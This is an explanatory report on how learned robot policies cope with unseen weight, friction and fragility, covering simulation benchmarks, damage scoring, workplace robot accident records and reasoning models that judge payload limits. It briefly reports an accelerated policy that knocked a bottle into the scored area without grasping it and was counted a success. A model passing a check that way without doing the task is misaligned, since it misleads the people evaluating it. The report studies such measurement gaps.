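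Most failures came before the throw. In 29% of failed attempts, the arm made no meaningful progress toward the object, and in another 22% it arrived in a pose from which it couldn't grasp. Hidden properties cannot explain these failures, since the gripper wasn't yet holding anything. *PhyDEX* also varies camera angles, lighting, scenes and starting positions, which are more likely causes. In a further 38.5%, the gripper failed to secure the object or dropped it, and friction and balance may have contributed. Only about 11% of failures were throws that missed. But the throws also went badly. The arm grasped the object in 21% of attempts, and only 5.6% of those attempts ended with the object in the container.

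*PhyDEX* tested whether missing information was part of the problem by adding each object's true properties to the policies' input. For evenly weighted objects and one fixed container, success rose by 12.5 percentage points for GR00T N1.7 and 24 for ForceVLA, which the paper describes as roughly doubling it. DynamicVLA did not improve. Each gain exceeds that model's score on the same task in the main results (6% and 10%), so this test probably used less randomisation. The test shows how much a perfect estimate of the hidden properties could help, and a real robot relying on its sensors would gain less.

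A test on a real arm removed most of the visual variety. The researchers printed three cubes that looked identical. One was uniform, one had a metal insert near a corner, and one was hollow and light, and for that one they also put slippery tape on the gripper's fingers. Each policy trained on 300 demonstrations per cube and then made 50 throws with each:

| Cube | GR00T N1.7 | DynamicVLA | ForceVLA |
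|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 16% | 0% | 58% |
| Metal insert near a corner | 12% | 0% | 56% |
| Hollow, with slippery fingers | 4% | 0% | 40% |

The off-centre weight made little difference, but the hollow cube was clearly harder to handle. Because the hollow cube was both lighter and taped, the result doesn't show which change mattered.

*PhyDEX* attributes ForceVLA's large lead to its force sensor, but ForceVLA also led in simulation when no hidden property changed between attempts. With all randomisation switched off, it threw evenly weighted objects into a fixed container in 44% of attempts, compared with 18% for GR00T N1.7. ForceVLA must therefore have had some other advantage as well. Running it with and without its force readings would show how much of the lead comes from the sensor.

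### Benchmarks with weightless objects

Many popular benchmarks could not reveal a problem with weight because almost all their objects are too light. LIBERO gives every object a density of 100 kg per cubic metre, a tenth that of water, as Xu also notes. LIBERO's movable objects weigh between 5 and 136 g, with a median of 23 g, according to *RoboAda*, by Zhang and colleagues. By the grip formula, two fingers that each press with 10 newtons can hold a 23 g object at a friction coefficient of just over 0.01, so almost any grasp works.

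*Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same flaw in RoboCasa and RoboTwin. RoboCasa, a benchmark of kitchen tasks, uses LIBERO's density for most objects. In RoboTwin, more than 60% of the places where the code creates a movable object give it a default mass of 10 g. RoboTwin's hammer weighs 1 g, while a real one weighs about 600 g.

This also changes how to interpret *RoboTwin-Phys*, which multiplies the masses in RoboTwin by up to 4. If it kept the default masses, many of its heaviest objects weigh 40 g and its hammer weighs at most 4 g, which is only 3 g above the default. That increase can hardly explain why π0.5 completed the hammer task in only 8% of runs there, compared with 79% in RoboTwin's ordinary version, as measured by Chen and colleagues.

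In LIBERO, moderate changes in mass can leave a policy's success rate unchanged. In a pilot for *RoboAda*, Zhang and colleagues made objects 20 times heavier and cut friction to a tenth, and the policy's success rate did not change. The median object would then weigh 460 g, which is still light for a strong simulated arm. The friction result may partly reflect LIBERO's physics engine, MuJoCo, which by default applies the higher of the two surfaces' friction values at each contact. Lowering only the object's friction therefore has no effect if the fingertips have a higher value. Zhang and colleagues then made objects 100 times heavier, and five policies succeeded in 55–63% of runs.

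Individual tasks can be more sensitive. Chen and colleagues were investigating why some methods that speed up a policy by approximating its calculations also seemed to make it more successful. They gave objects realistic masses and compared π0.5 with a version that runs about 2.6 times as fast. In the table, each pair of success rates gives the result before and after the correction:

| Task | Mass before and after | π0.5 | Faster version |
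|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer (RoboTwin) | 1 g, 600 g | 79%, 27% | 87%, 19% |
| Place a fan (RoboTwin) | 10 g, 600 g | 40%, 38% | 61%, 33% |
| Stack three blocks (RoboTwin) | 10 g, 50 g | 26%, 34% | 26%, 31% |
| Put a mug in a microwave (LIBERO) | 31 g, 300 g | 94%, 60% | 98%, 56% |
| Place two mugs, one made heavier (LIBERO) | 16 g, 250 g | 98%, 88% | 94%, 82% |
| Push a plate (LIBERO) | 12 g, 150 g | 100%, 86% | 100%, 90% |

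In three of the six tasks, the correction reversed the ranking. With a 10 g fan, the faster version led by 21 percentage points, but with a 600 g fan it trailed by 5. A grasp near the edge held the fan at 10 g but let it slip at 600 g, so tests with the light fan did not reveal the difference in grasp quality. Both versions stacked heavier blocks more often, though, perhaps because those blocks are harder to knock over.

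The mug in the microwave became about ten times heavier, a change well within the range of the *RoboAda* pilot, yet π0.5's success still fell by 34 points. Xu's full containers, which were 8 to 25 times heavier than the originals, also lowered success for every policy, although the new wording and images account for part of the drop. A null result for one policy is therefore weak evidence about other policies or about any single task.

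Some of the loss is easy to recover with further training. When Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations with the 600 g fan, its success rate rose from 38% to 53%. Such training helps only when objects of one type all weigh about the same.

### Measuring damage

Most simulators don't model damage, so a simulated egg survives any squeeze. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) added a damage calculation to two simulators of household tasks, OmniGibson and RoboCasa. The robot and each object start with a health of 100, which falls toward 0 as force, heat, cold or liquid damages them.

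For damage by force, the calculation takes the contact forces on each rigid part of an object and splits them according to how the part is accelerating. *F*∥ is the total force along the acceleration, which is large in a knock or a fall. *F*⊥ is the total force at right angles to it, which is large when something squeezes the part without moving it much. The load on the part is

*ε* = *αF*∥ + *βF*⊥,

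where *α* and *β* set how sensitive the part is to each kind of force. At every time step, its health falls by

*Λ* × max(*ε* − *E*, 0),

where *E* is the load it can bear and *Λ* sets how fast any excess damages it. An object is only as healthy as its most damaged part. Damage from heat, cold and liquid follows the same pattern, and begins when the temperature leaves a safe range or too much liquid touches the part.

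Suppose a wine glass with *β* = 0.5, *E* = 15 newtons and *Λ* = 100 is held still between two fingers. If each finger presses with 14 newtons, the load is 0.5 × 28 = 14 newtons and the glass is unharmed. At 16 newtons per finger, the load exceeds the 15-newton limit by 1 newton, and the glass loses all 100 points in one time step. The outcome depends heavily on these values, which someone has to choose for each object, and Balaji and colleagues describe the damage models as approximations. A health score is therefore better at distinguishing rough handling from gentle handling than at predicting whether a particular glass would break.

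They tested GR00T without training it further on the tasks, with 30 runs of each. A run counted as safe only if the policy completed the task and caused no damage at all:

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
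| Pick up a scrubber | 28% | 8% |
| Move an item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |
| Attach a camera | 8% | 4% |

On average, GR00T completed 60% of runs but only 11% without damage. When the task was moving an item to the microwave, every completed run was safe. The failed runs must have been very destructive, though, because average health across all runs of that task was only 29, which implies an average of about 12 for the failed runs. Even a count of safe completions leaves out damage done in failed runs.

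This test shows that GR00T often uses too much force under ordinary conditions, but not how much worse the problem gets when an object is heavier or more fragile than it looks. Balaji and colleagues did not change any object's hidden properties, and half of the tasks involve doors, knobs or buttons.

Damage readings can also help train safer policies. On a real arm, Balaji and colleagues compared two policies on putting a cereal box on a shelf beside fragile items and pouring water near a laptop. One had learned from demonstrations by people who saw no damage readings, and the other only from demonstrations in which every object's health stayed at 95 or above. Their success rates were similar, at 70% and 75%, but the first behaved unsafely in 75% of trials, for example by toppling a bottle or spilling water on the laptop, and the second in 15%. Although each policy made only ten attempts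 per task, the difference in unsafe behavior is too large to be chance. Both policies received the objects' positions directly instead of camera images.

### Counting collisions

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 75 simulated tasks in which breaking a safety rule ends the run as a failure. Four groups of tasks cover physical safety: grasping an object by a suitable part, working with a person, avoiding clutter on a table, and avoiding a hand that holds something. A fifth group tests whether a model refuses unsafe instructions. The better of two models refused 36% of the subtlest unsafe instructions.

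After training on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, eight vision-language-action models (VLAs) attempted the physical tasks. π0.5, the best overall, succeeded in 35–89% of runs, depending on the type and difficulty of the task. OpenVLA's success rate never exceeded 22%.

Many of the failures were harmless. In the hardest tasks where the robot had to avoid a hand, π0.5 succeeded in 51% of runs and collided in 10%, so about four in five of its failures involved no collision. Across the benchmark, policies often stopped, moved back and forth until time ran out, or picked up the wrong object. A conventional motion planner with privileged information about the scene succeeded in 87% of the same runs and had no collisions.

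Collisions can also become more frequent while the success rate barely changes. When Cui and colleagues rearranged the objects in one group of table tasks, π0.5's success rate fell only from 58.0% to 56.3%, but its collision rate more than doubled, from 2.7% to 6.3%.

*LIBERO-Safety* and *OOPSIEVERSE* measure different kinds of harm. *LIBERO-Safety* checks only whether a collision rule was broken, so a light touch counts the same as a hard blow, and a robot that crushes an egg without hitting anything else may break no rule. The damage calculation in *OOPSIEVERSE* accounts for the amount of force, but it depends on estimated limits for every object. *LIBERO-Safety* varies appearance, layout and the robot's starting position, but not mass or friction, so it provides no evidence about hidden properties.

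### What a success rate can establish

A fall in success can show that a hidden property has disrupted a policy, but the size of the fall is much less informative because it depends on the range of masses and frictions the researchers chose. The 32–44% figure in *RoboTwin-Phys* is an average over its own mixture of conditions. A kitchen has a different mixture, so the figure does not predict how often a robot will fail there.

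A run can also count as a success even when the policy handles an object carelessly. In one RoboTwin task, a policy has to pick up bottles and drop them into a bin. Chen and colleagues saw an accelerated policy knock a bottle off the table without grasping it. The bottle rolled into the area that the program checks, so the run counted as a success. When they also required the gripper to be above the bin shortly before a bottle arrived, the accelerated policy's success rate fell from 28% to 22%, while the original policy's stayed at 24%.

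Measuring rare harm takes far more trials than most benchmarks run. If a policy causes no damage in 50 runs, its true rate of damage could still be as high as 5.8% (at 95% confidence, from (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05). At that rate, a home robot that handled 100 objects a day would damage about six of them. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without damage, and those runs would have to cover the objects and conditions the robot will meet.

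None of these four benchmarks both changes an object's physics without changing its appearance and measures the resulting damage. Doing both looks feasible because the damage calculation in *OOPSIEVERSE* already runs on MuJoCo, where researchers can set an object's mass directly. Repeating a task with an empty jug and a full one would show whether the extra weight makes a policy leave the jug on the table or drop it on the floor.

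## What do reports of accidents and failures on real robots show?

Simulated benchmarks can show that a heavier or more slippery object disrupts a policy, but learning whether such errors injure people requires records from real robots. Most public records concern conventional industrial robots, which typically injure people who have entered the robot's working area to fix a fault. No public record of the accidents below establishes that the robot misjudged an object's weight, surface or material. This is weak evidence that such errors are harmless, because the records rarely describe the object.

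### Kinds of record

Evidence about real robots comes from several kinds of record, each with its own gaps:

| Record | What it can show | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's accident file | That a serious injury occurred, and roughly how | The object's weight, the robot's forces, the software, accidents without an injury |
| Workers' compensation claim | Minor injuries as well as serious ones, and their cost | Circumstances beyond a few sentences, injuries outside work |
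| Court filing | Internal tests and messages that a company did not publish | Independent checks of one side's account |
| Press report | Near misses and other events that regulators may not cover | Causes, logged forces |
| Maker's disclosure | Logs and test results that only the maker holds | Anything the maker prefers not to publish |
| Laboratory failure analysis | How often each type of failure occurs, including harmless ones | Injuries, conditions outside the laboratory |

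### People inside the robot's working area

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths involving robots in a federal census of fatal work injuries. In 32 of them, the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact with the person. At least 24 happened during maintenance. Of the 17 whose descriptions specified the kind of maintenance, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

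The fault behind a robot accident is often small. The technical manual of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) describes a worker who cleaned a light sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor then sent the signal to resume, and the robot struck the worker. *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes an 18-year-old who entered a robot enclosure to clean a sensor in December 2024. The entrance sensors stopped the robot, but a coworker who didn't know he was inside reset it from the control panel, and he died. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces the account of a death in 2018. A 63-year-old employee adjusted a sensor, asked the operator to restart the robots, and watched two cycles without incident. During the third, the employee stepped into one robot's area, and the robot came down on the employee's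 head.

In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), Sanders, Şener and Chen analysed 77 accidents from 2015 to 2022. The severe injuries that people survived were mostly to the hands, head and torso when the robot was stationary, and to the legs and feet when it was mobile.

The pattern partly reflects how factories use robots. Fences keep people away during normal operation, so much of the danger arises when someone goes inside the fence to fix something. A robot in a home has no fence, and people may be within its reach all day. We therefore can't use factory accident records to predict how household robots will injure people.

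An object's hidden property could also contribute to a factory accident without appearing in the record. If a part slips out of a gripper and jams a machine, the robot may hit a worker who goes in to clear the jam. An investigator would probably classify this as a maintenance accident. Errors about objects can also lead to injury indirectly. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) reports that the first robot-related death in the United States, in January 1979, followed a problem with the automated inventory system at a Ford factory.

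### Missing information about the object

OSHA's manual lists failed grippers and released parts as causes of injury, and warns that any change to the object being handled can affect how a robot moves. The accident records seldom contain enough detail to show whether the object contributed.

OSHA's *Accident Search Results* lists 20 cases from January 2019 to February 2024 returned by a search for "robot" in its accident database. Nine were fatal, including one death from natural causes. Each case has a short title. The title of one fatal case, from October 2019, describes an employee struck by a "rejected" fibre concrete board, but doesn't specify whether a robot was holding the board or why it moved.

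Another case from 2019 may involve a misjudged surface, though the surface was under the robot rather than in its gripper. A painting robot slid off the roof of a water tower, and its operator fell too, landed in a tree and suffered multiple fractures. The Machine Record's *Employee And Robot Painter Fall From Top Of Water Tower* doesn't explain why the robot slid. The roof could have been wet or too steep, or the operator could have steered the robot too close to the edge.

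Compensation claims are more numerous but not much more informative. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims, 85% of them for injuries that kept the worker off work for a week or less. Each claim came with a description of one to three sentences. In 33% of claims, this was too short to establish whether the robot had power, and in 55%, whether it was in a cage. In 28% of claims, an object or a piece of equipment struck the worker, which covers both a part falling from a gripper and an arm swinging into someone. Another 21% involved overexertion, such as a back strain from loading parts, so many "robot-related" injuries involve no error by the robot.

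A full investigation produces far more detail. After a robot killed a die-cast operator in 1984, federal investigators recorded in CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* how far the operator's air hose reached, when he had attended safety training, and how long a neighbouring worker had heard the hose hissing. An investigation this thorough could also record the weight and surface of whatever the robot was holding.

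The totals are also uncertain because the census had no separate injury code for robots. Layne had to search for words such as "robot" and "driverless" instead, and believes the search missed some deaths. A standard classification would make cases easier to find, according to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*.

### Humanoids in 2025 and 2026

Most of the workplace data predate robot foundation models. More recent information about humanoids comes largely from a lawsuit and from the press.

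Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Figure is a US company that builds general-purpose humanoids. Gruendel alleges that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). The law firm DDG describes Helix, the AI system in Figure's robots, as designed to learn from demonstrations and adapt to situations that nobody has defined in advance.

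The complaint alleges that in impact tests in July 2025, the robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain" (quoted by Gizmodo). Gruendel calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that the gash was three quarters of an inch deep, while *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports a quarter of an inch.

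Figure told CNBC that Gruendel was "terminated for poor performance" and called his allegations "falsehoods", according to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*. The complaint alleges that he received a raise of $10,000 a year the day after the impact test. These claims were untested when the reports appeared.

The allegations concern how hard a robot can hit. Even if they are true, neither the impact test nor the damaged refrigerator is evidence that a robot misjudged a load. The two issues are related, though, because a test with an empty hand would understate the danger of a blow from a robot carrying something heavy.

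Press reports describe other incidents but give little information about their causes. *Ρομπότ εκτός ελέγχου ρίχνει κλωτσιές σε μηχανικό σε δοκιμαστική λειτουργία* (iefimerida.gr, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a robot made by the Chinese company Unitree kicked out during a test and nearly hit an engineer in the face. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes another robot in China that, a month earlier, hit a wall while training for a competition, then fell on its back, throwing off sparks. Both incidents look like failures of movement or balance rather than of object handling. Without logs, an outsider can't tell whether a learned policy, a conventional controller, a remote operator or a broken part caused them.

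Incident databases built from news have the same limits. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), covers Gruendel's lawsuit and includes an AI-generated summary. Because entries can cover alleged dangers, the number of entries is not a count of injuries.

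### How learned policies fail on a cheap real arm

Laboratory studies give more detail about failures, although they rarely involve injuries. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) tested four policies on the SO-101, an inexpensive open-source tabletop arm. Three of the policies, π0.5, SmolVLA and Wall-X, are VLAs. The fourth, ACT, learns from demonstrations without first learning from general images and text.

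The researchers trained every policy on 100 demonstrations of each task, which a person recorded by operating the same arm remotely. They then ran each policy 20 times per task, for 320 runs in total. A run counted as a success only if the objects ended up in the right place without human help.

| Policy | Move a pen | Sort blocks by colour | Pack snacks in a box | Put a pen in a holder | All tasks |
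|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 56% |
| Wall-X | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 51% |
| ACT | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 34% |
| SmolVLA | 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 33% |

With 20 runs, individual results are imprecise. For example, π0.5's 11 successes at packing are compatible with a true success rate from about 32% to 77%.

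Yu and Qiu classified the 181 failures into four types:

- **Grasp instability** (171 failures): the gripper didn't get a stable hold on the object, or the object slipped.
- **Repetition loop** (171): the arm repeated movements without making progress.
- **State mismatch** (130): the policy carried on as if an earlier step had worked, for example by moving to the box after a failed grasp.
- **Precision misalignment** (17): the arm did the right thing but not accurately enough.

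The paper describes these labels as the single main cause of each failure, but the counts add up to 489, so most failures must have several labels. Grasp instability and repetition occurred in nearly all failures, so they do little to distinguish the policies. State mismatch varied more, from 46% of π0.5's failures to 98% of ACT's.

The policies recovered from errors in only 19 of the 127 opportunities that Yu and Qiu counted. π0.5 did best, with 8 of 26, and SmolVLA did worst, with 1 of 31. It's unclear what counted as an opportunity, because the paper defines it as any failure event but lists only 7 for ACT's colour sorting, where all 20 runs failed.

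Grasp instability is the type of failure that a misjudged weight or surface would most likely cause, but the study can't show how often misjudgment was the cause. Yu and Qiu didn't report what the objects weighed or how slippery they were, and the label covers both missing a pen entirely and letting it slip. The cheap hardware is another plausible cause, since the SO-101 has play in its joints, control delays and imperfect calibration between its camera and its movements.

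The two pen tasks suggest that grasp instability had causes other than hidden object properties. Across the four policies, it occurred in 12 of 80 runs when the task was to move a pen, and in 25 of 80 when the task was to put the pen in a holder. If the pens were alike, weight and friction can't explain that difference. The *PhyDEX* trials with identical-looking cubes are better evidence about the effects of hidden properties.

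Even harmless failures, such as dropping a pen, could put people at risk indirectly if they happen often. Someone who sees a robot repeatedly fumble an object may reach in to help, as factory workers do to clear a jam. If the policy continues its task, the arm may move while the person's hand is in the way.

### What would identify the cause of an injury

Suppose a household robot drops a 1.2 kg jar on someone's foot. If the friction coefficient between the jar and the two fingertips is 0.3, the grip formula requires about 20 newtons per finger to hold the jar still. The force that the policy requested and the force that the gripper applied would point to different causes:

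| Requested | Applied | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 10 N | 10 N | The policy didn't allow for the jar's weight or slipperiness |
| 25 N | 10 N | The gripper or its controller malfunctioned |
| 25 N | 25 N | The arm accelerated sharply, or something knocked the jar |

In the last case, the grip would hold until the upward acceleration exceeded about 2.7 m/s². Investigators could tell from a log of the arm's movement whether it did. They would also have to weigh the jar and test its surface against the fingertips soon after the accident, because its properties change if it spills or dries.

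Suresh and colleagues suggest that injury reports include the robot's model number. The software version matters too, because two robots of the same model can run different policies, and an update can change how a robot behaves. With the exact version, the camera images and the instruction, investigators could repeat the task with jars that look the same but differ in weight. If the policy dropped only the heavy ones, that would be strong evidence that weight was the cause. The record would also have to show whether the policy or a remote operator was in control.

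Estimating how often such accidents happen also requires data on use without accidents. Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years, but Suresh and colleagues couldn't calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable counts of employees. For household robots, a useful measure would be accidents per object handled, including drops and breakages that hurt nobody.

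## Can a model judge from pictures and words what a robot can safely handle?

A robot can avoid some accidents if a model recognizes, before the arm moves, that an object is too heavy or too fragile to pick up. Models have become good at this when an object's appearance reveals how heavy or fragile it is. They can't tell a full opaque carton from an empty one by looking, so in such cases a safe decision requires information from another source.

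### A planner above the action model

Some developers split the work between two models. A reasoning model, usually a vision-language model that takes images and text and produces text, breaks a person's request into steps. An action model, usually a VLA, carries out each step. In Google DeepMind's system (2025), the reasoning model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (ER stands for "embodied reasoning") sends the VLA a plain-language instruction for each step. With the newer Gemini Robotics ER 2, developers register the VLA as a tool that the reasoning model can call, much as it calls a web search (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*).

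Suppose someone asks a robot to clear out a garage. The reasoning model might send the instruction "put the paint tin on the shelf", check the camera images until the tin is there, and then send the next instruction. The arm won't try to lift an anvil unless the reasoning model sends an instruction to pick it up.

A payload rule belongs with the reasoning model. One example rule lets a robot lift up to 10 kg with one arm, requires both arms between 10 and 20 kg, and forbids anything heavier. To follow it, a model has to identify each object, estimate its weight, compare the estimate with the limits, and choose one arm, two arms or neither. A reasoning model can do all of this in text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces motor commands and usually can't refuse a task, and the VLAs that Xu tested didn't lift a carton more carefully when told it was full. An operator can also rewrite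 the rule when the robot gets a new gripper, without retraining either model.

The rule affects which objects the robot picks up, but not how it lifts them. After the reasoning model approves a lift, the VLA and the low-level controller determine the speed and grip. The reasoning model is also too slow to correct a lift that goes wrong. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 locates key moments in a video with an average error of 0.96 seconds, and Utomo (2026) notes in *Gemini Robotics 2* that its streaming interface accepts only one image per second. A dropped object can reach the floor before the next image arrives.

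### ASIMOV-2.0

ASIMOV-2.0 is a benchmark of physical safety judgement from Google DeepMind. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, based it on injury reports from US hospitals and on safety standards for industrial robots. It has three parts:

| Part | Material | What the model has to do | Results in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 319 written scenarios | Identify the likely injury and its severity, and judge how a given action would change the risk | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% on the type of injury; the best score on the effect of an action was 74% |
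| Video | 287 generated clips of 5 to 10 seconds | Recognise the risk and find the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury | Risk recognition was 40 points lower than on text for GPT-5 and 27 for Claude Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the last moment by 0.75 seconds on average |
| Constraints | 164 pairs of an image and a written limit | Point to the objects that the robot may handle | Models broke the limit in 38.6–75% of cases |

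The constraints part is closest to the problem of unknown objects. An image generator created each scene to suit a limit, such as a maximum weight or a type of gripper. The model received the limit and a request such as "Point to all objects you can safely lift", and answered with points in the image. The answer counted as a violation if any point fell inside the box marked around a forbidden object.

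Suppose the limit is 20 kg and the image shows a toolbox and a piano. A model passes if it points only to the toolbox and fails if it points to both. It also passes if it points to nothing, because the violation rate doesn't penalise leaving out objects that the robot could safely lift.

Gripper limits accounted for the most violations, 26% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 20% of GPT-5's. From this, Jindal and colleagues suggest that the models knew too little about robot hardware. But 37 of the 164 test items (23%) concerned grippers, so the models were not clearly worse at these than at other limits. The breakdown has no separate category for payload, so it doesn't show how well the models judged weight.

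Some violations occurred because the model misread the request, not because it misunderstood the physics. In one example, the rule forbade touching anything hot from friction, and the request was to point to items that met the constraints. Google's model correctly identified a glowing, smoking stretch of climbing rope as hot, but pointed to it because it misread the task as finding items that broke the rule.

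Mistakes of this kind may explain why a little training helped so much. Jindal and colleagues trained a version of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on 200 more pairs of images and limits. The worked examples listed every object in the image, marked each one as allowed or forbidden, and pointed only to the allowed ones. A second stage of training used reinforcement learning to penalise any point on a forbidden object. The trained model had the lowest violation rate of all the models tested, and its reasoning was half as long as before. Its accuracy on a separate pointing test fell by about 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The training images came from the same process as the test images, so the gain could be smaller on photographs of real rooms.

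The benchmark reveals little about hidden properties. An object in a generated image has no actual weight, so the raters could only judge what such an object would typically weigh. The researchers also kept an image only if at least 80% of raters agreed that it contained a forbidden object. This makes the labels more reliable, but it tends to remove ambiguous cases, such as a closed box that could hold either pillows or books.

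### Scores in 2026

Newer models have improved on the 2025 results. Graesser and Xu reported in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (April 2026) that this model was substantially better than version 1.5 at following limits such as not handling liquids or anything heavier than 20 kg. It also did better than the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash when it had to mark a point in the image, but worse when it had to draw a box around the object.

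Google released ER 2 in July. Utomo lists these scores from Google's comparison:

| Model | Following physical safety limits | Detecting people nearby (1 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are general-purpose models, so a model doesn't need special training for robotics to do well at following written limits. The gap between ER 2 and the others is wider on detecting people nearby.

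It is unclear how these scores relate to the 2025 violation rates. If ER 1.6 failed 52.8% of the same test, it did worse than the best models of September 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the improvement Google reported in April. Google may have changed the questions or the scoring. The gain from ER 1.6 to ER 2 is still large within the July comparison.

A score of 97.9% still means about one failure in 48 test items. The failure rate in a home could be much lower, because most household objects are far below a robot's payload limit. It could also be higher, because many of the objects near that limit are in closed containers.

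The outcome also depends on how well the robot carries out the reasoning model's decisions. In another of Google's tests, ER 2 scored 74.0% when a person operating the robot remotely carried out its instructions, but 60.0% when a VLA did, according to Utomo.

### Refusing, judging feasibility and asking

Supervising an action model takes more than pointing to the right objects. Google introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark with ER 2 to test how a reasoning model behaves while it directs a robot. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the benchmark measures how well the model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person to step in when it is uncertain.

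Faced with an unknown load, a model with these abilities might refuse to order a one-armed lift of a sack labelled 25 kg, recognise that the gripper cannot open wide enough for a large jar, or ask what is in a sealed crate. Google's launch posts give no scores for the benchmark; Utomo notes that they are in a separate technical report. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, argues that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but insufficient. The benchmark tests a model's behaviour, but it doesn't certify the whole robot or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

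*Inspect Robots* (2026) tested whether six language models would refuse four unsafe instructions while controlling a pair of robot arms. Four of the models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. The wording and the image make that harm obvious. An instruction to put a box on a high shelf sounds harmless even if the box is too heavy for the arms, so a model that refuses the mutilation instruction may still accept this one.

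Google does not offer ER 2 as a safety system. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical use. The ban includes healthcare, transportation and any area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read broadly, the ban could cover a home robot that carries heavy pans around children. Google also designs its models to stop when a person enters the robot's operating area, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this feature as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

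### Guessing mass and friction for a simulator

A payload rule needs only a rough estimate of weight because it gives a yes-or-no answer, but planning a push or a lift requires numerical values. In *SIMPACT*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to supply these values for a physics simulator.

The system starts with one colour and depth image. Other networks reconstruct the shape and position of each object, and the vision-language model estimates physical properties such as mass and friction. It then proposes ten plans, each a sequence of simple actions such as "descend", "grasp" and "push". The simulator runs every plan, and the model uses the results to write a better one, with up to three attempts. When a plan works in simulation, a real arm carries it out.

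Liu and colleagues tested this on seven tasks, with ten trials of each. In one task, the arm had to push a carton into line with others without toppling it. The system succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 20% when the model planned without the simulator. Across all seven tasks, the system's success rate ranged from 40% to 90%. The VLA π0.5, which had no training on these tasks, never succeeded.

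The model's estimates for the carton were consistent. In ten attempts, it put the mass between 1.0 and 1.05 kg and the friction coefficient between 0.3 and 0.5. To find out how much an error would matter, Liu and colleagues varied the friction coefficient:

| Friction coefficient | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 40% | 100% | 80% | 80% | 0% |

Moderate errors did little damage, probably because a low push is safe across a range of friction values. If a box's centre of mass is 4 cm in from its edge, the robot can push at heights up to 13 cm without tipping it when the friction coefficient is 0.3, and up to 8 cm when it is 0.5. A push at 6 cm is safe in both cases, so the planner can use either value. With a coefficient of 0.01, the limit is 4 metres, so no push on a carton would topple it. A simulator with that setting would not show that a high push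 would topple the real carton. With a coefficient of 10, friction is so strong that the carton doesn't move.

The test is less informative about mass. In a slow push, mass doesn't affect whether a box slides or tips, so the robot could have succeeded even if the estimate of 1 kg was far off. Such an error would matter much more if the robot had to choose a grip force.

The simulator's errors were also in the unsafe direction. Liu and colleagues compared the outcomes of 100 plans in simulation and on the real arm, and 89 agreed. The other 11 plans worked in simulation but failed on the arm. A robot that relies on such a simulator to approve its actions would therefore approve some that fail.

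The process took about six minutes per task, and the arm then followed the plan without correcting itself. After a failure, the system could update the simulator with the objects' new positions and plan again. Replanning led to success after three of six failed attempts to pivot a box upright. Liu and colleagues suggest also refining the physical estimates with data from real interaction.

### When two objects look the same

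Better reasoning cannot remove the basic limit of judging from pictures and words. A more capable model can learn that cartons of a certain size typically weigh about 1 kg when full, but it still can't tell whether a particular carton is full.

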